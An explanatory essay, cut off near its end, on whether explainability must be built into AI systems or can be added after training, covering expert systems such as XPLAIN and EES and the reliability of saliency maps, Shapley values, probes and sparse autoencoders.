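# Must explainability be built into an AI system, or can it be added after training?

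## What does it mean to build explainability in rather than add it later?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) research tries to establish why an AI system produced a particular output. Early AI programs were fairly easy to explain because people had written their rules and could read them. Most current systems use neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data, so nobody writes down the steps they follow. Some researchers therefore build tools that examine a network after training. Others change the data, the design or the training so that the finished network is easier to understand.

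Tools that explain networks after training became the mainstream. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) dates this to 2016, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, began to fund them and the EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which made explaining automated decisions a compliance matter. Some critics think that improving these tools will never be enough. They argue that a system can explain only what it represents, so developers who want explanations in terms of objects, causes and goals must design a system that represents them. The usual reply is that networks often form such representations during training without being designed to, and that researchers can find and test them afterwards.

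### What training requires of a network

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights. The developers feed in an example, compare the network's output with the right answer, and compute a single number, the loss, that measures the error. For a network that predicts the next word of a text, or whether a careful driver would brake, the loss is commonly

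L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, N for the number of examples, xᵢ for an input, yᵢ for the right answer, and p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) for the probability the network gives to that answer. If every right answer gets probability 1, the loss L is zero. An algorithm called gradient descent changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this many times.

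The loss formula uses only a network's outputs, so two networks that give the same probabilities have the same loss, even if an engineer could follow one of them line by line and could not understand the other. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers need to design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. One of their examples is a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). A person would add and carry, but the network had learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which handles numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

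So the system has internal structure, even if nobody designed it. A representation is a pattern inside a system that carries information about something and that the system uses to produce its behaviour. In a neural network, these patterns consist of activations, the intermediate numbers computed as the network processes an input. Sharkey and colleagues recount that researchers found single artificial neurons responding to several unrelated features, so reading a representation takes more than finding the right neuron.

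### The robot and the van

A delivery robot is driving along a street when a child on the pavement walks behind a parked van, out of the camera's view. The robot stops beside the van, and a bystander asks why.

A full answer would identify the child behind the van as the same child the camera saw two seconds earlier, although no pixel shows her now. This is a claim about object identity, which means being the same individual over time and not another that looks the same. The answer would also include a claim about causes, that the child might have stepped out in front of the robot if it had driven on. Finally, it would include the robot's goal of avoiding collisions.

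The loss does not determine whether the robot's network contains anything that corresponds to these. Training may have produced a network that keeps a record of the child's position while she is hidden. It may just as well have produced one that brakes whenever a small figure disappears at the edge of a large box, because braking usually followed in the training footage. The two networks could score the same on that footage but behave differently when two children walk behind the van and only one comes out. The network with a record of each child keeps the robot still, while the other may let it drive.

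### Looking from outside and looking inside

A post-hoc explanation comes from applying a method to a model after training, without changing how the model was trained. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) divides these methods into behavioural methods, which work with the model's inputs and outputs, and internal methods, which examine what happens between them.

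Feature attribution is the main behavioural technique. It gives each input a score for its contribution to one output, and the best-known tools, LIME and SHAP, estimate the scores by altering the inputs and recording how the output changes. For the robot, it might assign most of the decision to the camera and little to the speedometer. A saliency map gives such scores to the pixels of an image and displays them as a heat map, which here might glow along the rear edge of the van. (Many saliency maps rely on gradients from inside the network, so they sit awkwardly in a scheme of two kinds.)

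One internal method is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property, such as "hidden pedestrian", from the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for one thing. Circuit analysis identifies which components pass information to which others, then tests that account by altering the components. It could establish whether a pattern for the hidden child influences braking. Much of this work is called mechanistic interpretability. Chris Olah coined the term for reverse engineering networks, but according to *Mechanistic?* (2024), many researchers now use it for any inspection of a model's internals.

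An investigator who sees only inputs and outputs can tell the two possible robot networks apart only by finding a scene in which they behave differently, such as the one with two children. Someone with access to the internals can also look for a pattern that follows the hidden child. This helps, but finding such a pattern isn't conclusive, because a probe may pick up information that the network never uses.

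The word "post-hoc" obscures this difference, and writers define it in different ways. Swamy, Frej and Käser (2025), among the best-known critics, use it in *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Is Not Post-Hoc Explanations* to mean an explainer fitted on top of a black box after the decision, and they put gradient methods in a separate "in-hoc" class. Afroogh and colleagues criticize approximate stand-in models and importance scores, but recommend technical analysis of a model's own workings. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count sparse autoencoders and mechanistic interpretability as post-hoc, but they mainly criticize methods presented as helping users, and are much less critical of research into internals for its own sake. An argument against "post-hoc explanation" may therefore not apply to inspecting a model's internals.

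### Where explainability can enter the design

Built-in interpretability is interpretability that developers secure through their choice of training data, architecture or training objective.

The robot's developers could build explainability in through the data by labeling every hidden pedestrian in the footage and training the network to predict the labels as well as the braking. Swamy and colleagues propose using data more loosely. They would extract a graph of what a language model has learned at successive stages of training, look for gaps, and assemble more training data to fill them.

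Architecture is the arrangement of the network's parts. A very readable one is the generalized additive model,

F(x) = f₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ)

in which each input xᵢ contributes through its own function fᵢ, so that a person can plot every contribution as a curve. The price is that inputs cannot interact, and a robot has to weigh the distance of a child together with its own speed. A concept bottleneck relaxes this by making the prediction pass through a layer of human-named concepts, x → c → y, where c might include "child behind van". More ambitious again is an explicit world model: a separate, identifiable part of the design that predicts how the surroundings will change, including in response to the robot's actions.

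Developers can build explainability into the training objective by minimising L(θ) + λR(θ) instead of the original loss L(θ) alone. R penalises something that makes a network hard to read, such as the number of units active at once, and λ sets how much accuracy developers will trade for a more readable network.

Under a test from Gao and colleagues, interpretability is built in only if the readable component lies on the path of the computation, so that changing it changes the output. A robot with a screen that displays "child behind van" fails if an engineer can erase the message without affecting the brakes. Passing the test does not guarantee a detailed explanation. In InterpretCC, one design by Swamy and colleagues, a selector picks a few groups of inputs and sends only those to specialised sub-networks. The explanation "the model used these groups" is certain to be accurate because the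 sub-networks never receive the rest, but how they use the groups remains opaque. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) distinguish identifying which attributes a system used from explaining how it used them.

For the simplest models, there is little difference between built-in and post-hoc explanations. Linear regression is the standard example of a model that is readable by design. In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, Molnar notes that multiplying each input of a linear regression by its coefficient and subtracting the average effect gives Shapley values, the same quantities that SHAP estimates for black boxes.

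### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

Researchers call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, even if it is wrong about the system. A faithful explanation describes what produced the output, so it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the factors it cites. Suppose the robot explains that it stopped because of the child. Engineers can replay the scene with the van but without the child. If the robot drives on, the result supports the explanation. If it stops beside every parked van, the explanation was plausible but unfaithful.

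*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on tools that describe a model's activations in sentences, argues that a check on an explanation's faithfulness must be able to refute the explanation, and treats faithfulness as a matter of degree. That degree is harder to measure than to define, because researchers can inspect every activation but can't directly observe which ones amount to the reason for an output. They rely instead on proxy tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about faithfulness, notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

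*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a stricter definition, relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value to see what changes. The relevance scores must predict the observed effects of those interventions to within ξ, a condition the paper calls agreement. The definition also requires validity, which means that training must have prepared the model for the altered states that the interventions create. If engineers grey out the part of the picture that shows the child, and the network has never been trained on grey patches, its output may change more because the patch is unfamiliar than because the child is missing.

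Validity is a reasonable safeguard, but it favours building explainability in. It can rule out an explanation of an ordinary network as unfaithful even when all the explanation's predictions come true, because the network wasn't trained on the altered inputs. A defender of post-hoc methods can accept agreement as the standard and address the worry about strange inputs by choosing natural ones, such as footage of the same street with no child in it.

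### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Suppose the thing behind the van was a plastic bag that the network had classified as a child. "The robot stopped because its network represented a child behind the van" would then be a faithful explanation, even though no child was there. Afroogh and colleagues argue that XAI methods explain the model by default, and that users readily mistake the result for an explanation of the world. In their example, LIME marks age as important to a loan decision. This is not evidence that age affects whether people repay. Age may not even correlate with repayment, since a model can use it to cancel out age-related variation in other, more informative variables.

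There is an exception, which partly covers the robot. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) observes that when a bank uses a model to decide on loans, the model is itself the real-world mechanism that determines whether an applicant gets one. "Why did the bank refuse?" is therefore a question about both the model and the world, and so is "Why did the robot stop?" But the answer to "What would have happened to the child if the robot had driven on?" depends on physical facts such as braking distance. The most anyone can extract from the network is its prediction, and whether that prediction is right depends on conditions in the street.

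Molnar describes a stack of layers, with the world at the bottom, then the data, the model and the explanation. Interpretability by design merges the model and the explanation. Anyone who wants to read the model as an account of the world must still argue that its structure reflects the world, and often several models predict about equally well but imply different accounts.

### Who holds what

Critics of post-hoc explanation agree more about its flaws than about what should replace it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 for using models that people can read directly wherever the stakes are high. Swamy and colleagues argue that people who must act on a prediction, such as doctors, patients and students, need explanations that arrive within seconds, are accurate, suggest an action, make sense to non-specialists and stay consistent across similar cases. Post-hoc explainers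 often take tens of minutes and give conflicting explanations, so Swamy and colleagues want neural networks that are interpretable by design, rather than a return to decision trees. Afroogh and colleagues instead propose that, for the public, qualified experts verify a system's outputs, much as doctors relied on paracetamol for decades after clinical testing without a complete account of how it works.

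Defenders of inspecting trained networks believe the networks contain explanations that researchers can uncover. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) holds that this is true of networks that generalise. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) more cautiously describes the idea as a belief that guides the field but whose assumptions still need a theory. Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field has a long way to go, but they see reason to persist because networks that predict protein structure may represent things that no human yet knows. A system designed to use only concepts people can already name might leave those out.

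Advocates of training models to be explainable, whether through readable parts or models' reports on themselves, reply that developers control the training, so they may as well use it. Gao and colleagues maintain that large models can have readable structure and stay competitive, though they grant that restricting models to human concepts may reduce capability somewhat. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, write that many modern models, including large language models, have no known interpretable-by-design version. Much of this disagreement comes from the standards they apply. Moshkovitz and colleagues require explicitly specified decision logic kept to a human scale, whereas Gao and colleagues require readable components on the computation path.

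Others would first ask who the explanation is for, and only then how the system was built. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) starts from people's needs and concludes that no single technique suits them all. Sheh and Monteath think a plausible story may be enough for a user puzzled by a service robot, whereas a forensic investigator needs the true basis of the decision. Moshkovitz and colleagues think faithfulness is usually necessary but rarely sufficient, and that research has neglected the other things an explanation needs. With the help of a language model, they analysed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 77% proposed a new method and 11% included a study with users.

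## Can a system explain what it does not represent?

The critics' central claim, that a system can explain only what it represents, rests on a short argument:

1. Each kind of explanation cites a particular kind of content. A causal explanation, for instance, cites something that would have changed the outcome if it had been different, and an explanation by goals cites what the system was trying to bring about.
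2. A faithful explanation cites only what took part in producing the behaviour.
3. Content takes part in producing a system's behaviour only if the system represents it.
4. Therefore a faithful explanation of the system's behaviour cannot cite content that the system does not represent.

If nothing in the delivery robot's network represents the child once she is behind the van, then "it stopped because the child was still there" is at best a plausible story, and a better explanation tool could only make that story more convincing. If the argument works, the remedy has to be a change in what the system represents, made before any explanation tool is applied. Most of the argument's problems are in its third premise, which often goes unstated.

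Programmers met the problem in the 1970s, in systems whose every rule they had written themselves.

### Expert systems and their missing reasons

An expert system is a program that gives specialist advice by applying knowledge taken from human experts, often written as if-then rules. MYCIN, an early expert system, advised doctors on treating infections. It kept a trace of the rules it applied and translated them into English, so a doctor could ask why it was requesting a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion. *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994) reports that these two questions became the basis of nearly all the explanation facilities built by then.

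The limits of such translations showed up in the Digitalis Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. The dose that helps is not far below the dose that poisons, and some patients are more sensitive than others, so the program lowered the dose when it found a condition that increased sensitivity. In 1979 William Swartout, who had given the program its explanation routines, asked medical students and fellows to try it and recorded their questions. One asked why it recommended a temporary reduction. The program could not have given the reason. Swartout supplied it himself, he writes in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981): the patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug.

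The program's replies about calcium had the same gap. If a doctor asked why it wanted the patient's calcium level, it replied that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking the one due to calcium. It could also explain that if the level was above 10, it set a reduction factor to 0.75 and added high calcium to its list of reasons for a reduction. These replies were true and came straight from the code, but they left out the fact that high calcium, like digitalis, makes the heart more prone to dangerous rhythms. The programmers had used that fact to write the rule, but nobody had recorded it because the program worked without it. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing why the flour or baking powder is there.

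The programmers could have stored the missing sentence and displayed it when someone asked, an approach Swartout calls canned text. But if a programmer changes either the code or the text without updating the other, the explanation no longer matches the program.

### How XPLAIN kept the reasons

Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a program that wrote the advisory program and recorded how it had done so. He gave it two bodies of knowledge, a domain model and a set of domain principles. The domain model held facts about causes. For example, too much digitalis, high calcium and low potassium each increase the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm. The domain principles held methods. One method, which applied to any drug, was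 to check whether the patient had a finding that could cause the same dangerous change as too much of the drug, and to reduce the dose if so.

XPLAIN started from the goal of administering digitalis and split it into subgoals, one of which was to anticipate toxicity. It selected the principle above because its stated purpose matched that subgoal. Then it searched the domain model for findings that fitted the pattern and found two, high calcium and low potassium. Each match had to pass further tests. For example, the finding could not be the raised drug level itself, and its effect had to add to the drug's where the two causal chains met. For each match, XPLAIN filled in the blanks of the method, which turned one vague task into specific ones, such as checking whether potassium was low. Since a patient might have both conditions, it put the two checks in series and passed the dose from the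 first to the second. It kept splitting goals until it reached elementary operations such as multiplication.

For high calcium the finished program computed

D₂ = C × D₁

where D₁ is the dose before the adjustment, C a reduction constant and D₂ the dose afterwards. In Swartout's example the patient's calcium was 13, above the threshold of 11, C was 0.8, and the dose fell from 0.25 to 0.20.

The old routines could have described that arithmetic too, but XPLAIN had also kept the tree of goals that led down to it. When a doctor asked why the program requested the potassium level, XPLAIN stated the goal one level up, to anticipate toxicity. It then translated the causal pattern into English, with potassium and digitalis filled in. The explanation was that low potassium increases automaticity, which may cause fibrillation, and that digitalis also increases automaticity, so the system reduces the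 dose. When the doctor asked the same question about calcium, XPLAIN gave a shorter answer that noted the parallel with potassium.

Swartout attributes the improvement mainly to this record of reasons, since the routines that produced the English differed little from the old ones. This is fairly good evidence for the argument, although it comes from one researcher comparing two of his own programs.

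Writing the reasons down also exposed a mistake. The old Advisor had treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as another condition that increases sensitivity to digitalis, with a reduction factor of 0.67. That failed XPLAIN's test that effects must add up, so the developers went back to the medical literature. They found that myxedema slows the excretion of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug accumulates, but does not make patients more sensitive to it. It therefore belonged in the part of the program that modelled excretion. An explanation made by translating the old code into English would have repeated the mistake.

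XPLAIN could give justifications only from its recorded knowledge. It used the requirement about additive effects to write the program but could not explain that requirement to a doctor, which Swartout lists as one of its limitations.

XPLAIN also complicates premise 3, because it satisfies the premise only if "the system" includes the writer as well as the program it wrote. XPLAIN wrote the program once, and the program then ran unchanged, without consulting the domain model. If someone had deleted the link between potassium and automaticity from the model, the program would have kept recommending the same doses until XPLAIN rewrote it. The causal facts affected the advice only by helping to produce the program. A neural network's writer is gradient descent, which works from the loss and records no reasons.

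### From a record to a conversation

XPLAIN's successor, Explainable Expert Systems (EES), was a framework for building programs of this kind. DARPA sponsored it long before it funded explainable AI in 2016. In the project's final report, *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris blames existing systems' poor explanations partly on the missing design record and partly on rules that mixed up facts, methods and terminology. The systems also produced each explanation in one fixed form and could not help a user who did not understand it.

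The main demonstration was an adviser for programmers using the language Lisp. One of its recommendations was to replace the command setq with setf. A conventional expert system would have contained that rule but could not have justified it. The EES version started with only general knowledge, including a definition (a change improves maintainability if the new construct has a more general use than the old) and the facts that setq assigns values to simple variables and setf assigns them to a wider class, called generalized variables.

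EES derived the subgoal of applying changes that improve maintainability from the goal of improving maintainability. It had no plan for that subgoal, so it reformulated it. It split the changes into local ones, which require looking at only one expression, and distributed ones, which require looking at several. It then used the definition to redescribe the local changes as those whose new construct is more general than the old. Finally, it replaced this description with the individual changes that fitted it, including replacing setq with setf. EES recorded every step, including the kind of reformulation.

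When a user asked why he should make the change, EES answered that it would make his program easier to maintain. If he asked "why?" again, it gave the definition and the facts about the two commands. MYCIN would have taken the second "why?" as a question about the next goal up, in this case why anyone wants a maintainable program. EES had also recorded the plan of its previous answer, and used it to work out what the user was asking about. It could even answer "Huh?" with examples. Paris concedes that some programmers will disagree that setf is easier to maintain, and thinks this is a good reason to show them the rationale.

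In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) require "fidelity", meaning that an explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning. They conclude that the explainer must build its text from the same knowledge the system uses to solve problems. By then developers had also used EES to diagnose faults in a space station and in computer networks, and to help doctors prescribe treatment in cardiac intensive care.

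### Explaining without the original reasoning

Michael Wick took the opposite approach. His reconstructive explainer, Rex, left the expert system unchanged. After the system had reached a conclusion, a separate process with its own knowledge of the field built a causal chain from the input data to that conclusion. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argue that traces suit the engineers who maintain a system, while an effective explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add information. Wick believes that human experts do much the same, because they remember only part of how they solved a problem and combine it with other knowledge, such as what textbooks say. He called XPLAIN's explanations excellent but thought them best suited to engineers.

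A reconstructed explanation can differ greatly from the process that produced the answer. Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, describe a tool that justifies plans for cutting metal parts on a lathe. Its knowledge base might link a limit on the cutting speed for cast iron to a note in ordinary language that the tools would otherwise wear out quickly. Only the explainer uses this note. The explainer needs no trace of the planning, and it can justify a person's plan as well as the computer's. Its explanations show that a plan is good, which is what Kühn and Birk think users mostly want to know. But they would fit the plan equally well whoever made it, so they cannot be a faithful account of how the planner made it.

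Rex drops premise 2's demand for faithfulness, so it doesn't refute the argument. Many users may never need faithfulness, but they would in a case like myxedema. A reconstructive explainer with sound medical knowledge could have justified the old Advisor's lower dose by citing the slow excretion of the drug. That explanation would have been medically sound, but it would have hidden that the program was handling the disease as if it were something else.

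Neither design became popular with developers of expert systems. Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues reported in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (1998) that developers had been slow to adopt frameworks such as EES, which made them write down abstract knowledge that the system did not seem to need for its main job. Rex did not require that work, but it had to repeat much of the system's reasoning to explain it. Barzilay and colleagues proposed a compromise for a program that recommended computer security measures. A second engineer designed a separate representation used only for explanation, and the expert system filled it in as it reasoned.

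This avoids the duplicate reasoning and ties the explanation to the actual run more closely than Rex does. But the second representation plays no part in reaching the recommendation, so, like the message on the robot's screen, it could be erased without changing the outcome.

### "No explanation without semantics"

The argument returned when researchers tried to explain deep neural networks. One popular method, the counterfactual explanation, describes a change to the input that would have produced a different output. A bank might tell an applicant that it refused him a loan because his income was £30,000 and would have offered one at £45,000. A 2020 paper by Browne and Swift, which Walid Saba discusses in Communications of the ACM, criticises this method. They argue that counterfactual examples differ little from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to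 notice but enough to make a network misclassify them with high confidence. Knowing that some such alteration would have changed the answer tells a person very little. Browne and Swift hold that explanation requires semantics, an account of what the network's internal states mean, so researchers must either find a way to extract that meaning from the hidden layers or concede defeat.

They favoured extraction, and sketched what it might produce. The network labelled a picture "building" because hidden neuron 41435, which usually responds to hubcaps, had an activation of 0.32, and at 0.87 it would have labelled the picture "car". Saba accepts the slogan but thinks they should concede defeat. He relies on a 1988 critique of neural networks by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, and his reasoning runs as follows:

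1. There is no explanation without semantics.
2. There is no semantics unless one can take a compound apart again into the components that went into it.
3. Neural networks combine their components irreversibly.
4. So nobody can explain a neural network.

In a symbolic system, Saba argues, the syntactic structure is a map of how the parts fit together, so one can always get back to them. To show that a network lacks this, he takes a neuron with two inputs,

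a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, w₁ and w₂ the weights, and a the activation. Infinitely many combinations of these four numbers give a = 0.87. From the activation alone, nobody can recover what went into it.

The arithmetic is right, but an investigator with access to the network doesn't need to work backwards from 0.87. The weights are fixed after training, and she can record both inputs as the network runs. Symbolic programs depend on records too. Nobody can tell from the number 7 alone whether a program added 3 and 4 or 5 and 2, and MYCIN could explain its conclusions because it kept a trace. Saba's example therefore shows that an output does not record how it was computed, which is true of both kinds of system.

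Even a complete record of the activations is a list of numbers, and Saba points out that a single hidden unit usually doesn't represent anything a person could name, because networks spread a feature such as a cat's whiskers over many units. This makes meaning difficult to extract, but not impossible. The network that learned modular addition is a counterexample to Saba's conclusion, since researchers did work out its method. Saba also claims that networks would in theory need infinitely many examples to learn a simple pattern such as "someone likes something", but language models handle endless new sentences of this form after training on a finite amount of text.

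### Falling stones and robots on ice

A physicist can explain why a stone falls by citing gravity, and her explanation correctly predicts that the same stone would fall more slowly on the Moon. This meets the standard for a faithful explanation even though the stone represents nothing, so premise 3 is false as a general claim. Much of what a robot does can be explained in the same way. If it slides into a kerb because the road is icy, an engineer can faithfully cite the ice whether or not anything in the network represented it.

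Premise 3 is far more plausible for explanations that give the system's reasons. If there had been a child behind the van but the robot had not registered the child in any way, its stopping would have been lucky, but the child would not have been its reason for stopping. Similarly, a system pursues a goal only if something inside it guides its behaviour towards that outcome.

The premise also constrains systems that explain themselves. An engineer can bring her own knowledge of ice, but a robot that has to report why it slid needs its own representation of ice. To explain itself faithfully, it must also represent its own workings, at least roughly. A network might represent the hidden child and use this to brake, while the part that produces its verbal reports has no access to that fact. Tim Miller, a computer scientist who has surveyed research on explanation in the social sciences, proposes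 giving such systems an explanatory model of self. This model could differ from the mechanism that makes the decisions, and would explain them in terms people use, such as beliefs and intentions. The proposal has the same advantages as Rex and the same weakness, because the model of self can be clear, sensible and wrong about the mechanism.

### What counts as represented

The answer also depends heavily on how strictly one defines "represents". Saba wants symbols whose structure shows how the parts combine. Under the looser definition used so far, the pattern can extend over thousands of units and needs no label, as long as the system uses it. A network can therefore represent the hidden child without containing anything like a sentence about her.

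Even under the looser definition, the old Digitalis Advisor represented that certain conditions called for a smaller dose, but not why. Swartout wrote that the reasoning had been "compiled out". The code for myxedema had the same form as the code for calcium. Each checked for a condition, set a factor and recorded the condition as a reason. One condition makes the heart more vulnerable to the drug, and the other keeps the drug in the body for longer. Nothing in the program depended on that difference, so the reasons did not survive even implicitly in numbers such as 0.75. A doctor could tell the two apart only from her own knowledge of medicine.

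This suggests a test for implicit content. If a system represents something, there should be some situation in which it would act differently without that representation. For the robot, one such situation is the scene with two children. Some behavioural tendencies will still not count as implicit content. A robot might keep further away from vans on narrow streets because of how thousands of weights happen to combine, with no internal state that stands for caution. An observer may correctly call the robot cautious, but she is summarising its behaviour without having found its reason for it.

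### From "represented" to "built in"

Even where the argument holds, it establishes only that the system must represent the content. The critics conclude that developers must design the content in, which takes an extra step. That step was small for expert systems, because anything people left out of the program was absent. It is harder to justify for trained systems, because training can create representations that nobody designed.

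Swartout also considered analysing a finished program to recover the principles behind it. The idea enticed him because it could explain any program, even one written without explanation in mind. But he pointed out that the analyser would need a domain model and principles about as extensive as XPLAIN's, and would have to infer reasons from code that might fit more than one. Anyone who already had that knowledge could just as easily use it to generate the program. This last argument was persuasive for the digitalis program, but it is much weaker for a network that recognises pedestrians, because nobody knows how to write down the knowledge needed to generate one. The ambiguity is still a problem for anyone who inspects networks today.

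*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* uses the name Explanatory View Hypothesis for the belief that trained networks contain explanations researchers can uncover. A network that has memorised its examples instead of generalising may contain nothing that explains them. Any explanations researchers do find explain the model, whether or not the model is right about the world. A researcher could also find an explanation without being able to understand it, so the paper adds the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, roughly the conjecture that humans can come to understand the explanations that matter. It argues that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless this principle is true.

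Neither idea guarantees that a network will contain the particular content someone wants to cite. Training pushes a network to represent what helps it lower the loss, but the Digitalis Advisor lacked certain reasons because it could work without them. A network trained to imitate the Advisor's doses could match them perfectly by learning the thresholds and reduction factors, without representing automaticity. If developers instead trained it to predict how patients' heart rhythms respond to different doses, representing automaticity would help it much more.

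## How reliable are explanations extracted from a trained model?

Even if a network represents exactly what a good explanation would cite, researchers may misread it. One way to check an explanation tool is to try it on a model whose correct explanation is already known. Two very simple models are enough to check most of the tools below.

### Two models that agree on all the data

Suppose a delivery robot has to stop at pedestrian crossings. Input x₁ is 1 when the traffic light is red and 0 when it is green. Input x₂ is 1 when the crossing beeps to tell pedestrians they can walk, and 0 when it is silent. In the training footage the crossing beeps whenever the light is red and at no other time, so x₁ and x₂ are equal in every example. Two training runs might produce these models, where an output of 1 means "stop":

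A(x₁, x₂) = x₁

B(x₁, x₂) = x₂

Both models are right about every example. But A stops because of the light and B stops because of the beep, so the correct explanations of their behavior differ. More footage of the same kind would not reveal which model the robot has, but disconnecting the beeper would, because A stops at a silent red light and B drives on.

Models that perform equally well can have contradictory explanations, which researchers call explanatory multiplicity. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from a company that trains its own interpretable models, treats this as a deep problem for post-hoc methods, because the explanation depends on which model training happened to produce. It does, but that isn't a fault in the explanation. The data don't determine whether training will produce model A or model B, but once it has produced A, there is a right answer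 about A, and an intervention that separates the two inputs finds it.

Readable designs don't remove the multiplicity either, since A and B are about as readable as models can be. The company's training recipe keeps the list of concepts the same across training runs but lets the weights differ, so the model from one run could still rely on the light and the model from another on the beep.

### Saliency maps

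A gradient saliency map scores each input by

sᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

which is how fast the output f changes when input xᵢ changes by a tiny amount. One backward pass through the network gives the scores for every pixel at once. If we let the inputs of A vary continuously, its scores are 1 for the light and 0 for the beep, which is correct.

People who look at a gradient heat map usually want to know what would happen if part of the picture were missing. The gradient predicts the effect of such a large change only if the network is close to linear over that range, and ordinary training does not ensure this. When a network already assigns its answer a probability near 1, the gradient may be near zero even for the feature that decided the answer.

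In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues published a sanity check for saliency maps. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and recomputed the maps. A map that shows what the network has learned should then no longer look plausible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the maps could still look plausible. A map that mostly follows the outlines in a picture will look sensible whatever the network has learned. In 2019 one group found that minor changes to the data could alter such explanations substantially, and another found that an adversary could manipulate them without changing the predictions.

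### Shapley values and missing inputs

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. For a model with n input features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when it is given only the features in S. If the features arrive in random order, the first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S arrive before i, and the second is the change in output when i arrives after them. The scores always add up to the difference between the output with all the features and the output with none.

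The difficulty is v(S), because every input to a network must hold some number, so the tool has to fill in the absent ones. Suppose it fills them with 0 and we ask why A stopped at (1, 1). Then v is 0 when S is empty or contains only the beep, and 1 when S contains the light. The scores are 1 for the light and 0 for the beep. For B the scores are reversed, and both sets are correct.

To get them, however, the tool had to run the models on a red light without a beep and a beep without a red light, and neither combination occurs in the training data. This is harmless for A and B because we know their formulas. But a large network may react mainly to how unfamiliar such an input is, as it might with a grey patch over the child.

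A tool can avoid strange inputs by averaging the model's output over the real examples that match whatever it knows. Say the light is red in half of the footage. With nothing known, the average output is ½. Learning either feature reveals the other, so v is 1 as soon as one of them is known. The scores are then

φ₁ = φ₂ = ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = ¼

for A, and exactly the same for B. The tool has stayed with familiar inputs and lost the ability to tell the models apart. Any rule that allows only interventions resembling the training data has this cost, unless the developers put examples with missing inputs into the training.

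### Probes

A linear probe estimates the probability that some property is present from a network's activations h:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and researchers fit w and b on labelled examples. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain information about the property, but the network may not use it.

Model A does not use the beep, but a probe trained on the footage to detect the beep from A's activations would score 100%, because the activation that represents the light matches the beep every time. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ravichander and others in which probes extracted features that language models had encoded but did not use. Earlier experiments had recovered linguistic information with surprisingly high accuracy from randomised representations of words.

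Researchers have tried to limit what the probe can learn for itself, or to remove the information from the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. The second method, called amnesic probing, tests whether the model uses the information, but it could mislead an engineer studying A. Removing whatever predicts the beep would also remove the light, so A would stop working properly, and she might wrongly conclude that A had been relying on the beep. She would need examples in which the light and the beep don't occur together before she could remove only one of them.

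### Sparse autoencoders

Probes look for properties that a researcher has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find the network's own features. It approximates the activations x as

x ≈ x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

where dⱼ is the direction of feature j and zⱼ is its strength, which is zero for most features at any moment. In the standard version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ|zⱼ|. The squared error rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the λ term penalises using many features at once.

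This objective doesn't guarantee a unique set of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features when their random seeds, the numbers that set their initial weights, differ. A feature that appears with one seed but not another is a poor candidate for something the network itself uses in its computation.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations, so they knew which features the autoencoders should find. They made each activation, a list of 100 numbers, by combining about 20 of 3,200 feature directions, and gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct number of features to look for. When every feature was equally common, three of the four explained roughly two thirds of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the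 features. BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3 of the 3,200. The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 99.9%.

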